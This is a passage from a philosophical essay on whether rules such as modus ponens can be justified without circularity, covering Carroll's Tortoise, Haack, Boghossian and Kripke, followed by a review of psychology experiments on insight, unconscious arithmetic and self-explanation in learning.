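Most people would find that hard to believe, for a reason that has nothing to do with consciousness. A person uses the same idea to explain the test for 9 and to find the test for 99, so if they came to think the idea was wrong, they would doubt both. In the table, the two answers are separate entries, and changing one would not affect the other. Avigad's version of the account can exclude the table on these grounds because it describes how abilities depend on one another. Applying it means looking at how a system is organised as well as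 at its answers, but it still doesn't matter whether the system is a brain or a computer.

Nobody could build a table this large, so it can't explain how any real person or machine answers a wide range of new questions. They must use some more compact method, though it could still consist of many separate tricks, like the routes memorised by Skemp's visitor.

### Understanding without experience

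If the ability account is right, whether something understands and whether it is phenomenally conscious are separate questions. The unconscious copy of a mathematician would understand why the digit-sum test works, since it could do everything the mathematician does and its abilities would depend on one another in the same way. A computer with the same abilities, organised in a similar way, would understand too, whether or not it was conscious. Penrose's claim that genuine understanding requires awareness would therefore be false. His Gödelian argument would be unaffected, because mathematicians might still have an ability that no computer could have.

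People who value the experience of grasping something can accept much of this. In *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, McSweeney uses "grasping" for an experience of what it is like for something to be so, which she distinguishes from knowing the explanation. A person can grasp something false in this sense, for example by picturing the Sun as only twice the size of the Earth. McSweeney thinks this kind of grasp is worth having for its own sake. But because people can grasp falsehoods this way, they need something else to see why a rule never fails.

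Experience might still help people acquire the abilities. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove speculate that a being without feelings might never come to understand very much. Experience would then be one of the causes of understanding, and showing this would require evidence about how people learn and reason.

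## Whether every rule can be backed by a reason

Someone who understands a rule seems to need a reason why it works, whether understanding is an experience or an ability. For the digit-sum test, the reason is that every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9. But a person who gives this explanation is also using rules of inference such as modus ponens, and may not know why those rules preserve truth. If they have a reason, they presumably used some rule to infer from it that modus ponens preserves truth, and they would then need a reason why that rule works.

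### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, also taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote about logic. In 1895 the journal *Mind* published his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
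- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. It doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the missing statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. When the Tortoise asks why, he answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, which it hasn't accepted yet. Achilles writes it down as D, and the Tortoise accepts D but still not Z. Achilles protests that logic now forces it to accept Z. "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," the Tortoise replies, and dictates E. Months later they have reached 1,001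 steps, and the Tortoise says several million more are to come.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to the dialogue that nobody published a reply to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. These philosophers usually conclude from it that using a rule is different from believing a statement about it. Boghossian (2001) explains in *Knowledge of Logic* that being disposed to infer B whenever you believe A and "if A then B" is a different state from believing that modus ponens preserves truth, though a person can be in both. A small child may have the disposition without the belief, while the Tortoise has many beliefs about what follows from what but never draws the conclusion.

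Formal systems need rules too. If we removed every rule from Peano arithmetic and added axioms describing what the rules did, the new system would prove nothing except its axioms, however many we added. Gerhard Gentzen's natural deduction has rules but no axioms, and it can prove every truth of basic logic. So Achilles was wrong to ask the Tortoise to accept C. The Tortoise wouldn't need C if it had the habit of drawing conclusions from premises like A and B, and C wouldn't help it without some such habit.

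The dialogue shows that a reasoner needs at least one rule that isn't just another of its beliefs. The reasoner might still be able to give a reason why that rule works.

### Proving modus ponens with modus ponens

The obvious reason comes from the truth table for "if A then B", as mathematicians use the phrase:

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
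| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

A and "if A then B" are both true only in the first row, and B is true there too. The argument that modus ponens preserves truth is therefore short:

1. Suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true.
2. By the table, if A and "if A then B" are both true, then B is true.
3. So B is true.

Let P be the statement on line 1, that A and "if A then B" are both true, and let Q be the statement that B is true. Then line 2 is "if P then Q", so inferring Q on line 3 is itself an application of modus ponens.

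We could try to avoid this by crossing out rows of the table. A is true, so we cross out the last two rows. "If A then B" is true, so we cross out the second, which leaves only the first. But this relies on the rule that when we rule out all possibilities but one, the remaining one holds. That rule needs a reason as much as modus ponens does.

Evidence from experience doesn't help either. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that we should choose the combination of scientific theory and logic that best fits our observations. Boghossian replies that this choice takes reasoning. For example, someone might argue that the best set of predictions is the one with a certain feature, that one theory's predictions have it, and that they are therefore the best. He also points out that we can't comfortably conclude that the basic rules of logic have no justification, because we would have used them to reach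 that conclusion.

This kind of circularity is less serious than assuming the conclusion. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises can "prove" anything. The truth-table argument has no premise stating that modus ponens is valid. It uses the rule once and concludes that the rule works in every case. Boghossian calls such arguments rule-circular and notes that they can fail, since the premises they need may not be available.

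### An invalid rule that passes the same test

In *The Justification of Deduction* (1976), the philosopher Susan Haack argued that deduction is no easier to justify than induction, which draws general conclusions from observed cases. Someone who defends induction by saying that it has usually worked so far is using induction. Haack thought that the truth-table defence of modus ponens had the same problem, and she showed this with an invalid rule that she called "modus morons". It infers A from B and "if A then B", as when someone concludes that a number ends in 0 because it is even and all numbers ending in 0 are even.

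A person who uses modus morons can defend it as follows, in the version that Varzi gives in a review of Haack's *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*:

1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
4. So A is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are both correct. According to line 3, if A is true, then line 2 holds. Line 2 does hold, so the person uses modus morons to conclude that A is true. We can object that this step is invalid, but the person can object in the same way to our use of modus ponens on line 3 of the earlier argument. Both rules pass if an argument for a rule is allowed to use that rule.

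The philosopher Michael Dummett had already argued, in a 1973 paper, that defending deduction differs from defending induction. Induction needs an argument that would persuade someone who doubts it. Nobody seriously doubts modus ponens, so it needs only an explanation of why it works, and that explanation can use the rule itself. Haack replied in 1982 that if universal acceptance removed the need for persuasion, any belief that everyone held would be justified. She added that if circular explanations counted, there would be one for modus morons too.

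Dummett seems right that the truth table is informative to someone who already uses modus ponens. It connects the rule with the meaning of "if", much as the strings of nines connect the digit-sum test with place value. But people who used modus morons could feel that their argument for it explained their rule equally well, so feeling that a rule makes sense does not show that it preserves truth.

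In *Deviant Rules*, Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues (2016) reply to Haack by showing differences between the two rules that don't depend on these circular arguments. Logicians usually allow us to assert "if A then B" when we can derive B from the assumption that A is true. If B is known to be true, we can do this for any A. For example, 4,572 is even, so we can assert "if 4,571 is divisible by 9, then 4,572 is even". Modus morons then lets us conclude that 4,571 is divisible by 9, which is false. We could prove any statement this way, so adding modus morons to a system makes it useless.

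In her response, *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack thanks them and says she never thought modus morons was a good rule. That is fair, since her challenge was to say how we could justify using modus ponens but not modus morons. Their result gives an excellent reason to reject modus morons, but only to someone who can reason that a rule that proves everything is bad, that modus morons proves everything, and that modus morons is therefore bad. This reasoning takes a step very like modus ponens.

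*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) tries to avoid circularity by defending induction with a deductive argument, relative to one aim of inquiry, and deduction with an inductive argument, relative to a different aim. It doesn't claim to justify both together, and it gives someone who doubts all reasoning no reason to trust any of it.

### Tonk

One appealing view is that modus ponens needs no reason because it is part of what "if" means. On this view, anyone who refused to infer B from A and "if A then B" would not be using the word as we do.

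In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", to show that adopting rules for a word is not always enough to justify them. One rule for tonk lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets us infer B from "A tonk B". So from "4,572 is even" we can infer "4,572 is even tonk 4,572 is odd", and from that we can infer that 4,572 is odd. If adopting rules were always enough to justify them, we could justify any conclusion by making up a word.

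Tonk also has a circular defence, which Boghossian credits to the philosopher Crispin Wright. Its premise, modelled on what we say about "and", is that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when P is true tonk Q is true. If P is true, the first tonk rule gives "P is true tonk Q is true", so by the premise, "P tonk Q" is true. This appears to show that the first rule preserves truth, and a similar argument appears to support the second.

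Boghossian's solution is that a person may use a rule without first justifying it if the rule is part of what gives a logical word its meaning for them. Without such rules for "if", for example, they couldn't have thoughts containing that word, so there would be nothing to justify. On his account, a logical word means whatever would make its basic rules preserve truth, so a rule that really gives a word its meaning can't be invalid.

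No meaning for "tonk" would make both of its rules preserve truth. If A is true and B is false, the first rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false. So "tonk" has no meaning, and nobody is entitled to use its rules. Modus morons fails too, because it is invalid on the meaning that the ordinary rules give "if".

Boghossian thinks that a circular argument can justify belief in a rule that passes this test. He admits that such an argument would never persuade a sceptic, who could deny that modus ponens is part of the meaning of "if". He concludes that we can have good reasons that cannot persuade a determined sceptic, and thinks our reasons for believing in other minds are probably of this kind.

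The weak point is the idea that people who understand "if" must use particular rules. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, based on the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. People also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was far more likely to. Many philosophers think the example is flawed, but nobody doubts that McGee understands the word "if". In *Blind Reasoning*, a pair of papers by Boghossian and Timothy Williamson, Williamson also challenges the view of concepts that Boghossian's proposal depends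 on. Boghossian himself says there is still no definitive answer to what makes a rule part of a word's meaning.

### Blind but blameless

In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian asks what makes an inference a good one for the person who draws it. It isn't enough that the rule preserves truth. Suppose someone is told that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ isn't equal to zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this inference never leads from truth to falsehood. But if they had never heard of any proof, they would have no good reason to believe the conclusion.

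So it seems the person must also be able to know, just by thinking about it, that the premises support the conclusion. For modus ponens, this raises Carroll's problem again. If the person knows that every inference of this form is valid, they still have to reason that this particular inference has the form and is therefore valid. If they know directly that this particular inference is valid, they still seem to have to reason from its validity and their good grounds for the premises to the conclusion that they have good grounds for what follows. Either way, they must already be able to reason well to meet the requirement.

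Boghossian concludes that the most basic reasoning must be "blind but blameless". People who reason this way don't know that the rule they're using is valid, but they do nothing wrong by using it. The inference about Fermat's theorem isn't blameless in this way, since understanding the word "power" or "number" doesn't require making it.

Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, objects that being entitled to use a rule is worthless unless we can also justify the claim that it is valid. This seems right for most rules, such as the digit-sum test. But if the justification must come first, or must not use the rule, nobody could give one for the rules they use to justify everything else.

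### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian later turned to what inferring is. *What is inference* (2012) describes a person who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that they are. This inference is quick and takes little effort, but it is still something the person does. One belief can also cause another without any inference. For example, the thought of rain might remind someone of a holiday in Wales and so cause them to believe that they left their umbrella there.

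Boghossian proposed the *taking condition* to separate the two. To infer something, a person must take their premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. The condition fits the contrast between understanding a rule and merely following it. A pupil who infers that 4,572 is divisible by 9 takes the digit sum to support this, while a calculator that displays the same answer may not take anything to support it.

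The condition may restart Carroll's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the person has to get from that belief to the conclusion. If that step is another inference, it requires another taking, and so on. The belief isn't enough in any case, because a pupil can believe on a teacher's word that some premises support a conclusion without being able to see how.

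Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, concludes that we should drop the condition. Declan Smithies reaches the same conclusion in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Smithies argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we think we gain by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is, but doesn't claim that it is incoherent.

Another option is to keep the taking condition but give up the idea that taking is a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a mind can move from one thought to another because of rules built into how it works, and that this is enough for it to implicitly take the first to support the second. This avoids the regress because the built-in rules aren't premises. But nothing in their account obviously prevents a computer from having such rules too. Anyone using the taking condition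 to show that computers don't infer would have to explain why built-in rules count as taking in a brain but not in a machine.

Boghossian wouldn't accept rules that operate entirely outside a person's awareness. He is interested in reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they are moving from some beliefs to others. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues describe a firefighter who lacked this awareness. He was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire at the back of a house. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He suddenly ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The heat and quiet he had noticed probably led to his decision, but he couldn't have given them as his reasons. By contrast, someone who infers from the rain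 that the streets are wet can give their reason straight away. In Block's terms, the two cases differ in access-consciousness, because only the second person's reason is available for report and further reasoning. They may also differ in experience, but the firefighter's case doesn't settle that.

### Following a rule without interpreting it

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a related regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), about how a person knows what a rule tells them to do. Suppose a pupil is unsure how to apply "add up the digits" to a number longer than any she has seen. Her teacher can explain the instruction with another instruction, but she can misunderstand that too. If she needed an interpretation every time, she could never start adding. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that we exhibit it in what we call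 following the rule or going against it in actual cases. He wrote that he is inclined to say "This is simply what I do" when he has run out of justifications.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more sceptical argument from these passages. In his example, you have never added numbers as large as 57, and a sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for smaller numbers but otherwise always gives 5. If so, you should now answer 5 to 68 + 57. Your past answers fit both meanings. You may have told yourself to count two heaps of objects together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Your tendency to answer 125 doesn't show that you meant addition either, because people also have tendencies to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add.

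Kripke also considered whether meaning addition might be a special experience. He replied that even if you had a distinctive feeling whenever you used the word "plus", you couldn't work out from it what to answer for 68 + 57. He read Wittgenstein as holding that no fact about you alone makes it true that you mean addition. On this view, we say that you do because your answers agree closely enough with those of the people around you. Many readers of Wittgenstein reject this interpretation, partly because his remark about grasping a rule without interpreting it seems to be his way out of the problem.

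Kripke's argument also applies to machines. A calculator gives only finitely many answers and sometimes breaks down, so its behaviour doesn't determine which function it computes, just as a person's behaviour doesn't determine which rule they follow. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that people follow rules in a deeper sense than machines do. If anything, it counts against using an experience to explain any such difference.

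### Where the reasons run out

A person who explains the digit-sum test can go on to explain the rules for remainders, and then the principle of induction behind them. Eventually they reach a few rules, such as modus ponens, that they can defend only by using them. Theorem provers that check themselves also rely on something they haven't proved. Since people also end up just applying some rules, the fact that a machine does so isn't a good reason to deny that it understands.

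This helps the case for machines less than it may seem to. The boy who put the decimal point in the wrong place lacked a reason he could have had. People who can explain where the point goes understand something he didn't, even though they can't give an independent reason for modus ponens. Similarly, there is a reason the digit-sum test works, and a program that can only apply the test lacks it.

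Penrose can accept most of this. Modus ponens isn't one of the obscure rules he said mathematicians don't bow down to, and his Gödelian argument requires only that people trust the rules they use, not that they have a reason for each one. But then he can't call a reasoner merely mechanical for trusting a rule without an independent reason. He needs to say that people can see the validity of modus ponens in some way that a machine can't.

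BonJour's rational insight is supposed to be this kind of seeing. Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what it consists of. Ordinary sight works because objects affect our eyes, but the relation between A, B and "if A then B" is abstract and can't affect anything. He also argues that insight wouldn't stop the regress even if we had it, because a person who sees that modus ponens is valid must still apply this knowledge to a particular case.

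Wright suggested that a defender of insight should say that seeing an inference is valid gives a person a reason to accept the conclusion directly, rather than another premise to reason from. This answer is coherent, and I think it is the only way insight could stop the regress.

But an insight that works this way has the same role as Boghossian's blind disposition, which also takes a person from the premises to the conclusion without a further premise, so a defender of insight has to explain what insight adds.

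One answer is that insight lets people tell good rules from bad ones. A feeling of obviousness can't do this alone, because someone brought up to use modus morons might find it just as obvious. A better answer is that people who have the insight are aware of what makes the rule valid. For modus ponens, this might be the fact that B is true in the only row of the truth table where both premises are true. That fact has to be available to guide their reasoning, so they need access-consciousness of it. Bourget and the ability theorists disagree about whether they must also experience it. The regress doesn't help to answer that question, because whatever takes a reasoner directly from premises to conclusion stops the regress, whether or not there is anything it is like to make the step.

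## What experiments on people show about insight and awareness

Someone who suddenly sees why the digit-sum test works usually feels certain they are right. If this kind of insight gives people reasons for belief, as BonJour thought, the feeling should accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Psychologists have tested this using puzzles with known answers.

### How often sudden insights are right

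In a *remote associates* puzzle, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with each of them. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". People sometimes find the answer by trying one word after another, and sometimes it just comes to them. In most of these experiments, participants say after each puzzle whether they solved it by insight or by analysis.

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with verbal, visual and mixed puzzles. In each, the solutions that people called insights were right more often, on average, than those they reached by analysis. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* gives the figures as 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis, with 15 seconds for each puzzle.

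*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a larger test with 435 people. On remote associates puzzles, 63% of their insights were right, compared with 38% of the answers they reached by analysis. On two similar kinds of puzzle, the figures were 38% compared with 19%, and 63% compared with 34%. So insight does seem to have an advantage, but more than a third of the insights on remote associates were wrong, as were most of the insights on one of the other kinds of puzzle.

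Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches consciousness only when unconscious processing has finished, whereas someone working step by step can stop early and guess. Consistent with this, analysis produced more wrong answers relative to timeouts than insight did. The gap in accuracy may therefore partly reflect how badly people analyse problems in 15 seconds, a limit that a mathematician checking a proof does not face. People can also quickly check that "apple" forms "pineapple", "crab apple" and "apple sauce", so some of their certainty may come from a check they hardly notice.

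Working out a magic trick is closer to understanding a reason, because the viewer has to explain something. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* notes that Amory Danek and colleagues found the same advantage for insight with magic tricks. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* describes a trick in which a ball vanishes and then reappears under a cup. A viewer who realises that there are two balls can explain both the vanishing and the reappearance, while one who notices only that the magician never put the ball in his hand can explain just the vanishing. The first viewer has found the fact that the rest of the trick depends on, like a pupil who notices that ten is one more than nine. But people can also find such a fact without any sudden feeling, and they reported insight in only 29% of the 971 trials.

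*Insight Is Not in the Problem* found that the feeling of insight is associated with correct answers even on problems that people usually solve step by step. Its results couldn't separate the feeling from the way people reached the answer. Most of this research has the same limit, because an experimenter can't easily give only one of two groups the feeling while both solve the same puzzle in the same way.

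### When the feeling misleads

Experimenters can make people feel insight about wrong answers. In the two experiments in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants saw words related to a target word and then tried to solve anagrams that looked like the target but had a different solution. As a made-up example, someone who has just read "bed", "dream" and "night" might take SLEETP for a jumbled "sleep", though it has one letter too many and the solution is "pestle". The great majority of false "aha" moments came on anagrams like this. The second experiment showed that both the related words and the resemblance were needed to produce them. The false insights felt weaker than true ones, as Danek and Jennifer Wiley had also found, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

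Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that people use the feeling of insight as a quick substitute for going back over the evidence. This usually works, but it could mislead them if the feeling came from something irrelevant. In 2020, Ruben Laukkonen and three colleagues tested this by scrambling one word in each of several factual statements. The 300 participants rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had unscrambled the word, even when the statement was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment.

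*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* extends this finding to broad claims about life, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. It also raises the possibility that "aha" moments accompany changes of belief without causing them. Penrose rejects this view of consciousness. The experiments give some evidence against it, because unscrambling a word has no bearing on whether the claim is true. But solving an anagram also makes people pay attention and read the sentence more slowly, and either might affect their ratings whether or not they had an "aha" moment.

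These results are a problem for anyone who treats a feeling of certainty as proof, but less so for Bourget, who distinguishes a general feeling of understanding from an experience of the reason itself. Solving an anagram doesn't involve grasping a reason, so false insights about anagrams don't show that people can have the experience he describes when no such reason exists.

Research on how well people think they understand everyday objects addresses that question more directly. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. They rated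 their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and other researchers have since found it in children and in experts.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This means that the exercise doesn't simply make people modest about everything, and that people judge quite well whether they know how to do something but less well whether they know why it works.

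People may overestimate how well they understand a device because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which buttons to press, not to hear about radio waves. A person who can operate the speaker may therefore answer an easier question than the one the researcher asked. Skemp's pupils, who pointed to their correct answers as proof that they understood, may have done the same. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, asking people for an explanation exposed the gap in their understanding, which supports the ability theorists' practice of testing understanding by what people can do.

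### Sums with invisible numbers

Other experiments test whether people can follow rules without awareness. Penrose need not deny that they can, since he thinks computers follow rules without any awareness. But if people could apply a rule only to symbols they were aware of, awareness would seem to contribute to human reasoning.

In 2012 it looked as if people could do arithmetic without being aware of the symbols. Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, showed one eye an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and the other eye a rapidly changing pattern, which can keep the equation out of awareness for a second or two. Participants then read aloud a visible number. People who had solved the equation without seeing it should be slightly quicker to say "2" than another number.

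The effect was roughly 15 milliseconds in the first arithmetic experiment, and a second experiment found a similar effect. Both found it only for subtraction, although addition is easier. In a later experiment, people judged visible sums such as 9 + 6 = 15 after an invisible sum such as 8 + 7. They made mistakes 3.2% of the time when the two sums had the same answer and 4.4% when they didn't.

The main weakness is how Sklar and colleagues chose which participants' data to use. After the first experiment, they tested whether participants could tell anything about the hidden equations. They dropped the 21 who did better than chance and 4 more who reported seeing something, leaving 17 of 42. In the second experiment, they kept 30 of 65.

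Shanks (2017), in *Regressive research*, argued that this doesn't ensure that nobody saw the equations. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* explains why with a simulation of 50 people, who can on average pick the right one of two hidden stimuli 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The awareness test is noisy, so some people score lower than they should. A researcher who keeps only those who score below 50% is left with 18 people, but 14 of them can do better than chance and scored badly through bad luck. The researcher would conclude that they were unaware, and any effect of the stimuli on them would look unconscious.

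Sklar and two colleagues replied in 2021 that critics had exaggerated this danger and might dismiss real unconscious effects. The danger is smaller when the awareness test is more reliable, and with a perfectly reliable test nobody would get into the sample by luck.

Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, set this problem aside and reanalysed the original reaction times. For subtraction, the data favoured a model with the effect over one without it, but only by about 2 to 1. When they included the addition problems, the data favoured the model without the effect by about 5 to 1. They also did not find the usual pattern, in which an unseen number speeds up responses to nearby numbers more than to distant ones.

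They also tried to tell from each reaction time whether the visible number was the answer to the hidden equation. One method was right 51% of the time and another 53%, barely better than chance. I find this test less damaging than the others because a real difference of 15 milliseconds could easily be lost in the variation from one response to the next. It is still evidence against the claim that people reliably solve each equation.

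In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and colleagues reported the first direct replication. In 94 people, they found unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of the original result. Moors and Hesselmann asked for the data, and together with Karpinski's team they found a coding error. Both effects disappeared once they corrected it. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports that Karpinski then asked the journal to retract the paper. *A direct replication* (Karpinski and colleagues, 2018), a new version that also used 94 people, reported unconscious subtraction. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a success but quotes the paper's description of the effect as "weak". Because the result has changed with the analysis, it is poor evidence for either side.

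The best recent evidence concerns a related claim, reported by François Ric and Dominique Muller in 2012, that people can obey an invisible instruction to add two invisible digits. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated the study after a journal had reviewed and accepted their plan. They flashed the word "add" or "feel" for 30 milliseconds and then two digits for 20 milliseconds, with masking symbols before and after each. About a second later, a visible character appeared, and participants pressed a key to say whether it was a number. If "add" had made them add 2 and 3, they should have recognised 5 faster than after "feel".

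The original experiment found this with 32 people. Tal and Mudrik ran two experiments with 126 people in each and three times as many trials per person, and neither found it. The combined data were about eight times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The second experiment followed the original design closely. In a test afterwards, participants picked out the hidden instruction 58% of the time even on trials where they said they had seen nothing. So some information about the instruction reached them, but they still didn't add the digits.

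An average effect of zero could hide a real effect if unseen numbers made some people faster and others slower. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) checked earlier experiments that had found no effect and saw no reliable sign of this. But the dispute continues, and *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) argues that people can combine two unseen numbers in a simpler way, by registering how each compares with 5.

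Tal and Mudrik conclude that people may need consciousness to combine different kinds of information flexibly. This may be right, but a mask that hides a digit also weakens the signal the brain receives from it. The participants might have failed to add the digits because the signal was too weak. Their lack of awareness would then be another result of the weak signal, not the cause of the failure.

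These experiments measure something close to what Block calls access-consciousness, because psychologists count a person as aware of a digit if the person can report it or pick it out in a test. Someone who reports nothing might still have had a brief experience, like the person in Block's example who hears the drill before noticing it. Someone who reports the digit normally has both the access and the experience. So even if further experiments proved that nobody can add digits they can't report, we would know only that addition requires access to the digits, not whether the experience contributes anything.

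Being aware of digits is also different from being aware of adding them. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* describes an experiment in which people saw a pair such as 4 + 3 and then had to say whether a new digit had been in the pair. They took longer to reject 7, the sum, than to reject 9. They had evidently added the visible digits, although the task didn't require it and adding slowed them down. People can therefore apply a familiar rule without intending to or thinking about why it works.

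Some of the work that leads to an insight may also take place outside awareness. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* gave people hints that they couldn't report afterwards. A true hint nearly doubled the odds that a correct solution would feel like an insight. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* measured pupil size, which reflects mental effort, while people took an eight-minute break from a puzzle to do arithmetic. Those who later solved the puzzle had pupils that stayed steady in size throughout the break, but their arithmetic was no different from the others'. The researchers took this as a sign of unconscious work on the puzzle, though they acknowledged that other things also affect pupil size.

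If insight works this way, people become aware of a solution after much of the work of finding it is done. Bourget can accept this because he thinks a great deal of thought happens without grasp. It is harder to reconcile with the view that awareness produces the solution.

### Teaching pupils why

If the ability view is right, pupils who learn why a rule works should be able to do things that other pupils can't. The psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her colleagues have tested this with problems such as:

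7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + __

In the problem 7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + __, the missing number is 12. Many children write 19 or 26 because they take the equals sign as an instruction to add. A child can learn to cross out the number that appears on both sides and add the other two without learning that the two sides have to be equal. This rule doesn't help with 7 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __, where no number appears on both sides.

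In *Promoting Transfer*, Rittle-Johnson (2006) studied 85 children aged 8 to 11, some of whom were taught a correct procedure while others had to invent one. She asked some children in each group to explain answers to themselves. Both instruction and explaining helped children learn and remember a correct procedure. Explaining also helped them with unfamiliar problems, whether or not they had been taught. But neither instruction nor explaining led to greater gains on a separate test of whether children understood the concept. The children who explained may therefore have found a more widely useful procedure without knowing why it worked.

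*In pursuit of knowledge* (Matthews and Rittle-Johnson, 2009) more directly compared teaching the concept with teaching the procedure. In the first experiment, 40 children learned either what the equals sign means or a method for getting the answer. Those who learned the concept gave better explanations and understood it better, and they solved problems about as well as those who learned the method. So they had used their knowledge of what the sign means to work out how to get the answers. In a second experiment, all 48 children learned the concept, and asking some of them to explain answers to themselves made no further difference.

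This suggests that explaining helps children mainly when nobody has told them the reason. Explaining also takes time that they could spend on practice. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, gave one group of children extra problems to fill that time. Children who explained did better than children who solved the same number of problems without explaining. Their advantage over the group with extra practice was smaller and appeared on only some measures.

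Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis that combined 69 comparisons from many subjects. It measures effects by *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The average effect of prompting learners to explain was 0.55, but it depended a good deal on what the comparison group did:

| What the comparison group received | Effect (g) | Comparisons |
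|---|---|---|
| No additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| An explanation from the teacher or text | 0.35 | 6 |
| Another learning strategy | 0.30 | 7 |
| A mixture | 0.46 | 15 |

So perhaps half of the benefit comes from having an explanation, whoever produces it. The rest is harder to explain if understanding only requires hearing the right facts, and it fits Hills's view that people have to be able to use a reason for themselves. However, six comparisons are too few to support a firm conclusion.

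The average effect was 0.53 for transfer, which means using what one has learned on new kinds of problem. If scores follow a normal curve, an average learner who explained would do better than about 70% of the comparison group. But the effect on recalling the material was almost the same, at 0.50. If explaining worked mainly by showing learners why a rule holds, I would expect it to help more with new problems than with memory. Explaining may also help in simpler ways, such as by making people pay attention for longer.

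Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, combined results from mathematics studies only. They found that prompting pupils to explain the material to themselves led to small to moderate improvements in carrying out procedures, understanding concepts and applying procedures to new problems, at least on immediate tests. There was much less evidence from ordinary classrooms.

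None of these studies recorded what it was like for a child to understand the equals sign. *Now I Get It!* describes a rare experiment that studied both experience and transfer. In it, 56 adults took lessons about *geodesics*, the equivalent of straight lines on curved surfaces. On a globe, the equator is a geodesic but the other circles of latitude are not, which surprises most people. After lessons about the sphere, participants had to identify geodesics on other surfaces. At the end, 61% said they had experienced at least one "eureka" moment, when an idea came suddenly, with a feeling of certainty.

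These participants were better than the others at recognising surprising geodesics on surfaces they hadn't studied. That kind of success distinguishes understanding a rule from memorising it, so here the experience went with understanding. The experience may have helped them understand, or it may just have been how understanding felt to people who would have done well anyway. To find out, an experimenter would need to produce or prevent the experience without changing anything else about how the person learned, and it is hard to see how.

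## What AI systems show about rules and reasons

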